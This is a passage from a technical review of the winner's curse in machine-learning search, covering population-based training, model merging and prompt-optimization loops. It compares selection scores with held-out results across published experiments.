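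The random search results look like an ordinary winner's curse. With one tuning seed, the winner's cost rose by 59 points on new seeds, and with ten it did not rise. Averaging over more seeds reduced the luck in each score, as the theory predicts.

DEHB's results are harder to explain this way. Averaging ten independent seeds should remove most of the training luck, yet the cost still tripled on new seeds. Something else probably contributed, but the experiment does not identify it.

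Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three tuning seeds generally worsened test results because it made the search harder, but the evidence is mixed. On Pendulum, a second small control task, random search had a test cost of 159 with three tuning seeds, 398 with five and 150 with ten. Each figure averages only five searches, and the five-seed results varied enormously between searches.

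They also noticed that an unstable setting with mediocre average performance sometimes had one exceptional seed that beat every seed of a better, steadier setting. A search that scores each candidate on one run will tend to choose the unstable setting, for the same reason that a search ranking quick and thorough tests together favors the candidates it has tested least.

PB2 had similar trouble on a larger task, the video game Bigfish. The settings it chose did about five times worse on test seeds than on tuning seeds, even though each candidate had five tuning seeds.

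These experiments date from 2023 and mostly used small budgets, so the fourfold and fivefold drops may not be typical. The 2026 Humanoid tests also showed a drop, but a much smaller one. In both cases the researchers were testing the recipe, so a new agent's failure to learn the pendulum swing-up doesn't mean that an agent that already learned it has become worse.

### Copying without tuning

If lucky weights are valuable, copying them should help even when every agent has the same hyperparameters. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated robots by training 32 agents with identical, fixed hyperparameters. In one version, the worst quarter of the agents regularly copied the weights of the best quarter. In another, the agents trained independently.

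Copying improved the results on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Since the hyperparameters never changed, the improvement must have come from copying lucky members of the population. When ordinary population-based training also tuned the hyperparameters, the results on both tasks got worse.

Scoring noise played little part in these experiments. The researchers scored each agent on 512 episodes and repeated every experiment with seven seeds. They reported the highest score among the 32 agents, which is subject to the winner's curse, but the effect is small with so many episodes. Even if single episodes varied with a standard deviation of 1,000 points, the top score would be only about 90 points too high.

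The methods differed by far more than that in the long runs. The table gives scores after 50 million and 1 billion training steps, this time with hyperparameter tuning. The last column shows a new method that Doulazmi and colleagues designed.

| Task | Random search, 50 million | Ordinary population-based, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Ordinary population-based, 1 billion | New method, 1 billion |
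|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

At 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training beat random search on three of the five tasks and trailed it closely on Ant. At 1 billion steps, it trailed on four. On Walker2D, it gained 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its own score.

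### Short-sighted selection and lost diversity

Doulazmi and colleagues give two explanations for these failures. The first is the early fall in the learning rate that Dalibard and Jaderberg had seen on ImageNet. An agent with a lower learning rate improves at once by refining what it already does, so the others copy it. With low learning rates, the population can no longer find a better way to move. In one Humanoid run, progress stopped after 340 million steps. The researchers cite running on one leg as a habit that is hard to escape on this task, because almost any change makes the agent fall.

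This mistake would occur even with exact scores, because the agent that performs best now has the wrong hyperparameters for later training.

The second explanation is that copying makes the agents too similar. The runs with fixed hyperparameters support it, because the copying agents still ended up behind the independent ones on some tasks even though no learning rate could fall.

Noise can speed up the loss of diversity. Suppose all 32 agents are equally good, so that scoring noise alone decides which quarter of them copies which other quarter. In each round, some family lines disappear and no new ones start. By a rough calculation, all the agents will descend from a single founder after about 85 rounds. At one round per million steps, that is less than a tenth of a billion-step run. Real differences between agents shorten this time.

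In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues published, all the final agents descended from one initial agent. They point out that this must happen eventually, because the number of surviving founders can only fall. Convergence on similar hyperparameters is therefore weak evidence that those hyperparameters are good.

Adding agents does not reliably solve the problem. Increasing the population from 32 to 80 agents greatly improved ordinary population-based training on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D. On Humanoid, 64 agents did worse than 32, possibly because a larger population sooner finds a solution that scores well early but has little room to improve.

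### Guards in the copying rule

The simplest guard against inherited luck is to require stronger evidence before one agent copies another. In one rule from Jaderberg and colleagues, an agent picks another at random and copies it only if the other's recent scores are significantly higher in a t-test. *Mix & Match* (Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule to ten agents every 300 episodes, using each agent's last 30 episodes and a 5% significance level.

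To pass a two-sided test, the difference between two agents' mean scores has to be about half a standard deviation of a single episode's score with 30 episodes per agent, or nearly a whole standard deviation with ten. If all ten agents were equally good, about one false copy would still pass the test every four rounds.

The t-test protects only against scoring noise. An agent that is truly better will pass it whether its advantage came from good hyperparameters or lucky exploration.

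Another option is for an agent to copy another only if the other's score is higher by a fixed margin, such as more than five percentage points. This needs no statistics, but the right margin depends on how noisy the scores are. In the bit-string searches, too large a margin could block the last improvement forever. It does less harm in population-based training because agents keep learning whether or not they copy anyone.

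Longer intervals between rounds give real differences between agents more time to grow, which makes the scores more reliable. They also leave fewer rounds in which family lines can be lost. A billion-step run with 50 million steps between rounds has only 20 rounds. Selection can also reward settings whose benefits take longer to appear. But long intervals leave bad agents training for longer, which slows early progress. Doulazmi and colleagues found that most versions with intervals of 10, 25 or 50 million steps beat random search, and that the best interval was 50 million on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah.

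Their new method uses four copying intervals instead of one. It divides the 32 agents into groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, and lets weak agents copy from other groups. When an agent in a slower group copies one from a faster group, it takes only the weights and gets its hyperparameters from the best agent in its own group. This lets the slower group use a lucky or well-refined agent without adopting its hyperparameters. The method did worse when the researchers let hyperparameters move freely between groups.

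Dalibard and Jaderberg's method, FIRE PBT, is designed to predict long-term performance. It divides the population into groups, most of which are evaluated by how fast their networks improve when extra workers continue the training with another group's hyperparameters. A network passes to the next group only if its accuracy curve is higher than its rival's at significantly more points, at the 1% level. With 12 points to compare, it would have to be higher at 11 or more. Neighboring points on a training curve are not independent, so the real error rate is probably above 1%.

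New networks trained with schedules from FIRE PBT reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as with the hand-tuned schedule. But the method still chose its final network by the highest validation accuracy at any point in training. Going from 22 workers to 50 raised the chosen network's validation accuracy from 80.1% to 80.6%, while its test accuracy went from 76.2% to 76.1%. These differences are small compared with the variation between experiments, but they fit the usual pattern in which a larger search raises the winner's selection score more than its true performance.

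Chebykin and colleagues' search begins with short intervals, then restarts and doubles the interval each time progress stalls. To avoid reacting to noise, it smooths the record of best scores before deciding whether they have stopped rising. At a restart, half of the networks get new random weights. The others start from the best networks' weights, shrunk and with random noise added, which preserves part of what those networks learned and makes it easier to leave a dead end. Half of the hyperparameter settings are also random, and a statistical model based on earlier results chooses the rest.

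They tested the method on eight tasks, with eight networks per search and eight repeats. It did significantly better than four of the five earlier versions of population-based training, even when the researchers ran those versions with four different intervals and kept the best interval for each task. It did about as well as the fifth, BG-PBT, which also uses restarts. In a test on four of the tasks, keeping the interval constant after each restart did much more harm than increasing it more slowly.

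## Choosing among many merged models

Merging combines the weights of existing models in minutes, without any training, so a search can try hundreds or thousands of merges. Most of the computing goes into scoring them. Scoring each merge on fewer questions saves time but makes the search more likely to pick one that scored well by luck.

### How a search makes and scores merges

In a merge of two language models with the same architecture, each weight might be 0.6 times the first model's weight plus 0.4 times the second's. This generally works only if both models started from the same base model. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models, were merges.

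In one search, Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to try 1,000 merges, aiming to combine skills in Japanese and mathematics. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that scoring 1,000 merges on 1,000 math questions each would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card.

The gains can be large. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, merged a math specialist with a model trained to shop on websites. The math model scored 74 on math and 0 on shopping, and the shopping model scored 6 and 89. After 1,000 evaluations, their search produced merges that averaged 40 on math and 87 on shopping, measured on tasks not used in the search. The average of the two scores was 63, compared with 48 for the better parent. The merges lost almost half of the specialist's math score, but luck in selection can't explain an overall gain of this size on new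 tasks.

A merged model has no training run of its own, and any training luck in its parents' weights is part of its true fitness. The remaining errors in its score are item luck and, if the model samples its answers, scoring noise.

### Why 1,000 merges can behave like four

Merges of the same parents make many of the same errors. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Abrantes and colleagues tried every mixing weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.00001. This gave 100,001 candidates, but neighboring ones must have classified nearly every image alike. Choosing the best of them therefore left far fewer chances for a lucky score than choosing the best of 100,001 unrelated networks would have.

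The size of this effect depends on how often two merges differ, with one right and the other wrong. Suppose 1,000 merges would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and the search scores them on the same 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error e of five points. If every pair of merges has errors with correlation ρ, the Gaussian model gives

score inflation = κ_K × e × √(1 − ρ)

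At 50% accuracy, ρ equals one minus twice the share of questions on which two merges differ.

| Questions on which two merges differ | Correlation ρ | Inflation of the top score, in points | Number of independent merges with the same inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16.2 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 11.5 | about 56 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 7.2 | about 8 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4 |

The last column shows the effective number of candidates. It falls quickly because κ_K grows slowly with K, so a modest drop in inflation corresponds to a very large drop in the number of merges.

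Overlapping errors also make it easier to find a good merge. Suppose the merges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points. If the errors were independent, the winner's true accuracy would on average be 2.4 points above the mean of all the merges, and its score would be inflated by 15 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, its true accuracy would on average be 5.1 points above the mean, and its score would be inflated by 3.2 points.

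The shared error remains, because a set of questions may be too easy or too hard for all the merges. With a correlation of 0.9, this typically shifts every score up or down by 4.7 points, so measuring the winner's accuracy still requires new questions.

Real merges are not all equally correlated. Abrantes and colleagues tracked how often the models in their population agreed on which questions they got right. With a plain genetic algorithm, the 15 surviving models came to answer almost the same questions correctly. The discarded merges may have differed more.

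The paper's own method keeps the population diverse by splitting the credit for each question among the models that solve it. If all 15 models solve a question, each gets a fifteenth of a point, while a model that alone solves a question gets a whole point. This method averaged 63 on the test tasks, compared with 60 for the plain genetic algorithm. It probably also makes selection more likely to favor lucky models. Diverse merges have less overlap in their errors, and a lucky answer to a question that no other model solves counts 15 times as much as a correct answer to a question they all solve.

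### Scoring merges on a few questions

MERGE³, a method from Mencattini and colleagues, cuts the computation needed to score merged models about 50-fold. It picks a random sample of 20 to 100 questions and uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate how a merged model would do on the full set. More elaborate ways of picking the sample did no better than random choice.

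Item response theory gives each model a set of abilities and each question a difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·γ + β))

Here γ is a list of the model's abilities, a describes how much the question depends on each ability, and β is the question's difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues estimated a and β from the published answers of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had each parent answer the full set of questions once to estimate its abilities.

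They then assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. The merge answers only the sampled questions, and these answers determine the weights. The formula then uses the weights to predict the merge's results on the other questions. The final estimate is the average of the merge's accuracy on the sample and an estimate for the full set, which combines the sampled answers with the predictions.

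This works somewhat like shrinkage. Luck on 20 questions can raise a merge's predicted results only as far as some combination of its parents' abilities allows. The assumption can also cause errors, because merging sometimes damages abilities that both parents had.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the method's developers, compares the estimates with accuracy on the full question sets. The average error ranged from 3.1 to 5.7 points across five benchmarks and was largest on math. An earlier estimator not designed for merges was off by 3.7 to 7.1 points. These figures come from six existing merges. Errors for the winner of a search are likely to be larger and mostly overestimates, because the search picks merges with high estimates.

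The winners' accuracy on the remaining math questions, translated into Japanese, was lower when the search used fewer questions.

| Search | Merges scored | Questions per merge | Estimated time on one graphics card | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
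| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

The test has over 1,200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between 42% and 34% is unlikely to be test noise. That difference fits the idea that scores from 20 questions are a poor guide to which merge is best. But the table has one result per setting, and another search with the same settings might do better or worse.

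The seven-point gap between Akiba and colleagues' model and the best MERGE³ model is harder to interpret because Akiba and colleagues' search scored almost six times as many merges and used more questions. Mencattini and colleagues don't say whether that search used any of the test questions. If it did, its 49% score would be inflated.

Very small samples save little time. In Crisostomi's timings, building a merge took 160 seconds on the same type of card, while answering ten questions took 45. Cutting the sample from 30 questions to 20 therefore saved only 15 minutes in a ten-hour search, and the winner's test accuracy was four points lower.

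### Do the savings make the curse worse?

MERGE³ scores fewer merges, which reduces score inflation, and uses fewer questions, which increases it. The second effect is much stronger. Suppose a search uses raw accuracy, all merges have a true accuracy of 40%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The top score would be about 2 points too high with 1,000 merges and 1,000 questions, about 6 points too high with 175 merges and 100 questions, and 13 points too high with 175 merges and 20 questions. Item response theory should reduce the last two figures, but Mencattini and colleagues report no selection scores for their winners, so the actual inflation is unknown.

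They do offer a theorem meant to show that selecting on a sample is safe. According to the theorem, if the estimate for any given merge is off by at most ε on average, then the winner's estimated accuracy will, on average, be within ε of the best merge's true accuracy.

This is false in general because it leaves out the winner's curse. The proof assumes that the top score cannot be higher on average than the best merge's average score, but picking the top of several noisy scores makes it higher. For equally good merges with independent, normally distributed errors, the supposed limit, ε, is 0.80 standard deviations. The top score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three merges and 2.7 with 175, which is more than three times that limit.

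A second theorem makes the stronger assumption that no estimate is off by more than ε. The original version compared the best merge's true accuracy with the winner's estimated accuracy, which does not limit how bad the winner can be. Crisostomi's version compares the two true accuracies and shows that the winner is at most 2ε less accurate than the best merge, since the winner may be overrated by ε and the best merge underrated by ε. The thesis repeats the false theorem unchanged.

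The test results are still useful evidence that the merges improved, because the search never scored a merge on those questions. In another experiment, Mencattini and colleagues merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models and used 20 science questions per language for selection. On the remaining questions, the merge beat each single-language model in its own language, by 4 points in English and 19 in Dutch.

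The researchers estimated the parent models' abilities from their answers to all of the questions, including the test questions. This gave the search some indirect information about the test, but probably too little to explain gains of this size.

Public leaderboards offer less protection. Someone who makes 50 merges and publishes the one that does best on a leaderboard's questions has used those questions as a selection set. If others then choose parent models by their leaderboard scores, new merges can inherit the parents' luck on those questions along with their weights. Crisostomi lists overfitting to benchmarks as one of the main problems for evolutionary merging.

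### Measured gaps between selection and test scores

Abrantes and colleagues, like Mencattini and colleagues, report test scores for their merged language models but not the scores used to select them, so the inflation in the selection scores is unknown. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) compared both scores for small image classifiers. Most were ordinary trained networks or groups of networks that vote, but choosing among them poses the same problem.

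Pintelas and Livieris use the term "validation overfitting" for high selection scores that do not carry over to test data. If a researcher trains N networks and scores each at q points during training, the best score is the highest of N × q. With an error of standard deviation e, they derive a limit on its expected inflation:

score inflation ≤ e × √(2 ln(Nq))

The inequality gives only a maximum for inflation, though they describe it as the least that inflation will grow. With 20 checkpoints per network, going from 50 networks to 500 raises this limit from 3.7e to 4.3e. Actual inflation is probably well below the limit, because checkpoints from the same training run share much of their error.

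The table shows results for detecting skin cancer and faked faces when the selection and test images came from a random split. Scores combine the accuracy on the two classes, and the gap is the selection score minus the test score, in points.

| Method | Skin cancer: test score | Gap | Faked faces: test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 networks | 79.1 | 0.2 | 70.6 | 0.3 |
| Best of 500 networks | 80.2 | 0.8 | 71.5 | 0.9 |
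| Group of 3, chosen from 500 | 82.5 | 1.5 | 75.2 | 1.7 |
| Group of 10, chosen from 500 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 76.0 | 3.6 |
| Averaged weights, no selection | 81.2 | under 0.1 | 78.3 | under 0.1 |
| GeNeX, from 50 networks | 81.6 | under 0.1 | 78.8 | under 0.1 |

Choosing from 500 networks instead of 50 gave a better winner and a larger gap, as the Gaussian model predicts. The group-building method added one network at a time, always the one that most improved the selection score. Building a group of ten from 500 networks this way means comparing almost 5,000 possible additions. The gap was more than twice as large for groups of ten as for groups of three, and on skin cancer the group of ten did worse on the test than the group of three.

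GeNeX doesn't use scores to select networks while it is creating them. It trains each one for only one to three passes through the data and doesn't pick the best checkpoint. It then averages the weights of random pairs, adds a little noise and retrains the last layer. It chooses at random which of the resulting networks to keep.

GeNeX uses the selection images only afterward. It groups the networks by their predictions on these images and picks several from each group by five criteria, only one of which is the highest selection score. Others include how stable a network's predictions are on altered images and how typical it is of its group. GeNeX then averages the weights of the chosen networks in each group, which usually leaves three to five models, and combines these models' predictions in proportions fitted to the selection images.

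Pintelas and Livieris also designed test sets to differ from the training and selection images. The gaps were then much larger, but most of this was not a winner's curse, since even a single network trained for one pass with no selection had gaps of 2 to 17 points on the four tasks. Choosing from 500 networks instead of 50 added 1.5 to 6.4 points to the gap for the best single network, and its test score fell on three of the four tasks.

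On these harder tests, GeNeX had the highest score on three tasks and came a close second on skin cancer. Simply averaging weights scored only 0.3 to 1.2 points lower than GeNeX, and beat the best of 500 networks by 6 to 19 points. Averaging therefore seems to provide most of GeNeX's advantage over picking one winner, without the evolutionary steps.

### Averaging near-ties instead of picking one

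When several candidates score almost the same, a researcher can average their weights instead of keeping the top scorer. This average is called a model soup. It can work even though the top scorer is, on average, slightly better than the others.

Suppose the true scores of 1,000 merges have a spread of one point, and the errors that differ between merges have a spread of two points. The top scorer's true score is expected to be 1.4 points above the average merge, and the top ten's true scores 1.2 points above it on average. A model made by averaging those ten needs to be only about a quarter of a point better than they are on average to match the top scorer.

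Averaging simple weighted merges of the same parents gives another such merge. For example, averaging a 40:60 mix with a 60:40 mix gives a 50:50 mix. If good mixing weights lie close together, averaging the merges with nearly tied scores moves toward the middle of the good region and away from any one lucky setting. Averaging can fail if those merges come from separate regions with worse merges between them.

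Averaging avoids the winner's curse if the researcher chooses which models to average without looking at their scores, because a single score for the finished average is then unbiased. The weight-averaging method in the table worked this way, and its gap was under 0.1 points. However, it averaged networks during training, so the comparison does not directly show how well an average of finished merges would do.

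Choosing the ingredients by score reintroduces the winner's curse. In the example with 1,000 merges, the top ten's selection scores are inflated about 80% as much as the winner's. Averaging those ten models produces a new model with its own answers, but its selection score is likely to remain somewhat inflated, because the search chose the ingredients for doing well on those particular questions. Adding ingredients one at a time and keeping each one that raises the selection score creates many more chances to select for luck, as with the groups of ten classifiers. Making several averages and keeping the best also means choosing among noisy scores.

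## Reusing one selection set in self-improvement loops

A self-improvement loop proposes changes to a system, scores them, and keeps the ones that score better. Most loops score every proposal on the same selection set. Hu and Tang's prompt loops compare four new instructions with the current one in each of 20 rounds, always on the same 16 to 256 items.

This differs from making a single choice, because the winner of one round becomes the incumbent in the next and keeps its luck on those items. The error in a newcomer's measured gain is

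error in measured gain = newcomer's score inflation − incumbent's score inflation

Nobody chose the starting instruction for its score on these items, so its inflation is zero on average. Each later incumbent was selected for its score on them, so its inflation tends to be positive. Rescoring the incumbent on new items would remove this luck, but reusing the same items carries it into every later comparison.

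The inflation of every intermediate winner cancels out when we add up the errors of all the accepted changes, so the total gain of a run is overstated by the final winner's inflation minus the starting instruction's.

### Three sets of data to overfit

*A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems* (Igel, 2013) describes three ways evolved learners lose accuracy on new data. A candidate can overfit its training examples. The search can overfit the selection set, even if no candidate trains on it, because the same examples guide selection in every generation. The choice of the final result can also overfit the data used to make it. Cross-validation makes better use of the data within a generation, but the next generation still reuses the same examples.

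Igel recommends making the final choice on untouched data, and only among a few promising candidates, such as the best of each generation. A standard bound shows why this helps. If someone tests H classifiers on the same n examples, the probability that any of their measured error rates is off by ε or more is at most

2H × exp(−2ε²n)

H counts only the candidates in the final choice when the data is untouched, but on a reused selection set it must count every candidate the search could have produced, because earlier scores influenced which ones it produced. Igel also recommends measuring the winner's accuracy on yet another dataset.

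Igel tested this advice on an artificial problem in which the true error rate of every classifier could be calculated exactly. Each candidate specified which of 500 features a simple classifier should use. A run created 100 candidates in each of 500 generations and used 1,000 examples for training, 1,000 for selection and 100 for the final choice.

The best score improved throughout the run, but the true error of the best scorer fell and then rose. After 50 to 100 generations, using the 100 untouched examples to choose among the generations' winners gave a more accurate classifier than taking the highest scorer. Using those examples to choose among all the candidates did much worse early on and no better later. The best possible classifier for this problem is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, so many of the 50,000 candidates probably made no mistakes on 100 examples.

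When Igel drew new selection examples in every generation, the overfitting disappeared. The highest scorer was then a better choice than the winner on the small final set. Few searches have enough data to draw new examples this often.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured how luck builds up in language-model loops. They mainly used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to both write the instructions and follow them. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

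For each task, they set aside 600 held-out items, enough to estimate the real effect of a rewrite with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. In some runs, they scored every proposal on these items without feeding the results back into the loop.

On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round proposals were better than the starting instruction. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the incumbent, depending on the models and the task. The average later proposal lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a 14-billion-parameter model to write the proposals changed these figures little.

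To check the Gaussian model of the winner's curse, the researchers picked each round's best proposal using some of the held-out items, then used the remaining items to measure its true lead over the other proposals. When they used 16 items to pick, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead on those items was real. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the Gaussian model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. Replacing the Gaussian with the actual distribution of effects, including the rare, very harmful ones, reduced the error to 0.034.

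The model's predictions were also accurate on average in ordinary loops, as long as the selection set was new. For changes accepted in the first round, it predicted that measured gains would be too high by 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64, and they were too high by 9.1 and 3.2. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, measured gains were too high by 12.9 points instead of the predicted 7.0, although this average covers only four changes.

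### The preregistered runs

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, writing down its hypotheses and tests before the first run. They used new held-out items and ran each version of the loop eight times. The mistakes shown to the model as examples came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows average results in percentage points for greedy loops, which accept any proposal that scores higher than the incumbent.

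| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Final score too high by | Real gain, 64 items | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 8.0 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | −1.1 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

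The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. With 16 items on Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K or Banking77. More accurate scores can help only if the proposals include real improvements, and there may have been few for these two tasks. In earlier runs, greedy loops seemed to make the model worse on Banking77, but the preregistered runs did not confirm this.

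A one-sentence starting instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also tried a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that it had written in an earlier run. Over eight runs with 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after they knew the first results, so the comparison is exploratory.

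### Lock-in

When an incumbent's score is too high, it can block newcomers that are truly better. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Suppose an instruction has a true accuracy of 70% but answers 14 of 16 selection items correctly. A newcomer must then get at least 15 right to replace it. If the newcomer's true accuracy is 80% and its mistakes are unrelated to the incumbent's, it has only a 14% chance of doing so. If the incumbent had answered 11 correctly, about as many as expected, the newcomer would have had an 80% chance of winning.

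The effect is weaker if the new instruction shares the incumbent's luck. A small edit may leave nearly every answer unchanged. The new instruction then inherits that luck, which cancels out when the two scores are compared.

The preregistered greedy loops showed a pattern consistent with lock-in. With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation relative to the starting instruction's averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that, so it kept rising but more slowly. The measured gains of changes accepted against an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the Gaussian model predicts for a fresh selection set. This would happen if new candidates had to beat an incumbent whose score was already inflated by luck.

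The number of real improvements that lock-in blocks is unclear. The researchers scored every proposal in some runs. In the second half of those runs, only 1.7% of proposals beat the incumbent on the reused selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. But only 2.3% of proposals gained more than 1.8 points on the held-out items, about one standard error, so many of the held-out gains may have been noise.

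Lock-in also blocks harmful changes, just as an overvalued parent did in Arnold and Beyer's evolution strategies. In one small experiment on TREC, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set of 64 items every round. Over three runs, the loops accepted 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, compared with 16 changes, 25% of them harmful, when they reused the same items. The final real gain was 14.4 points with new items and 21.3 with reused ones.

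This suggests that lock-in protected the loop, since most proposals were harmful and new items gave each one a fresh chance to win by luck. However, the loops with new items also had fewer valid proposals per round, and three runs are too few to confirm this. The net effect of lock-in depends on how many good and bad changes it blocks, and on how much luck new candidates share with the incumbent. Hu and Tang did not separate these effects.

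Igel's redrawn selection sets worked better, but that experiment had 1,000 new examples per generation instead of 64.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same bias appears in widely available prompt optimizers. Hu and Tang tested two of them, GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. GEPA evolves instructions by having a language model reflect on mistakes. It scores candidates on the same validation set throughout, then returns the highest scorer. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start, then searches for the best one on a validation set.

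The table compares the gain in validation score with the real gain on 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations.

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
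| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, about half of the gain in GEPA's validation score was real. The optimizer's own validation scores can therefore be misleading. This doesn't mean that the gains published in the paper that introduced GEPA are inflated, because that paper measures accuracy on separate test sets.

With 256 items, GEPA's reported gains were much more accurate, but its instructions were no better. Evaluating each candidate used so much of the budget that GEPA found only three, and it reflected on mistakes about a tenth as often as with 16 items. The larger set still brought no detectable benefit when the researchers raised the budget to 2,250 evaluations. At that budget, the reported gain on TREC with 16 items was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5.

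MIPROv2 chose from essentially the same 16 instructions whichever validation set it used. With 256 items, it chose better and nearly doubled its real gain on TREC, where the larger set did better in all five runs. However, each trial took 16 times as many evaluations. A larger selection set therefore improves the outcome when the search has good candidates to distinguish, but may not when the same evaluations could have been used for more search.

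### Stricter rules for accepting changes

A loop can also require more evidence before replacing the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The significance test uses only the items that one candidate answers correctly and the other doesn't, and accepts the newcomer if it wins significantly more than half of them at the 5% level. The Bayesian threshold uses a pilot run to estimate how often proposals help and by how much, and accepts a newcomer if its expected true gain is positive. Select-then-confirm picks the best newcomer on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

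The table shows real gains in points with 16 selection items in the preregistered study.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Significance test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bayesian threshold | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |

On average, the Bayesian threshold did 2.1 points worse than greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm did 1.6 points worse. Neither difference is statistically significant, but there is no evidence that either rule helped.

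The significance test was too strict for such a small set. To pass, a new candidate had to win on at least five more items than it lost, a measured gain of at least 31 points. Loops that used the test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. This prevented losses on Banking77 but missed most of the available improvement on TREC.

Hu and Tang got different results when they tested one decision at a time on new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision by the Bayesian threshold raised it by 0.28 points. The threshold helped mainly by accepting far fewer changes. In a complete run on reused items, lock-in may already limit how many changes the greedy rule accepts, so a stricter rule has less to improve. The pilot estimates may also have been wrong. The threshold did worst on GSM8K, where those estimates came from a single run.

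Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, reports more favorable results for a strict rule. The PACE test treats each comparison between a new instruction and the current one as a series of bets, using only the items that exactly one of them answers correctly. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new instruction is right, and shrinks by half each time the current one is. The loop accepts the new instruction if the stake reaches 20.

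If the newcomer is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds no matter how often the loop checks the result, so the loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee fails if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the items across rounds.

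Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with a selection set of 40 problems. In one experiment, the only large improvement available was removing a harmful sentence from the starting instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance and PACE both gained 57 points on problems outside the selection set. Greedy acceptance also made several changes that brought no benefit, while PACE made only the useful one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy runs varied too much for five runs per rule to establish a difference.

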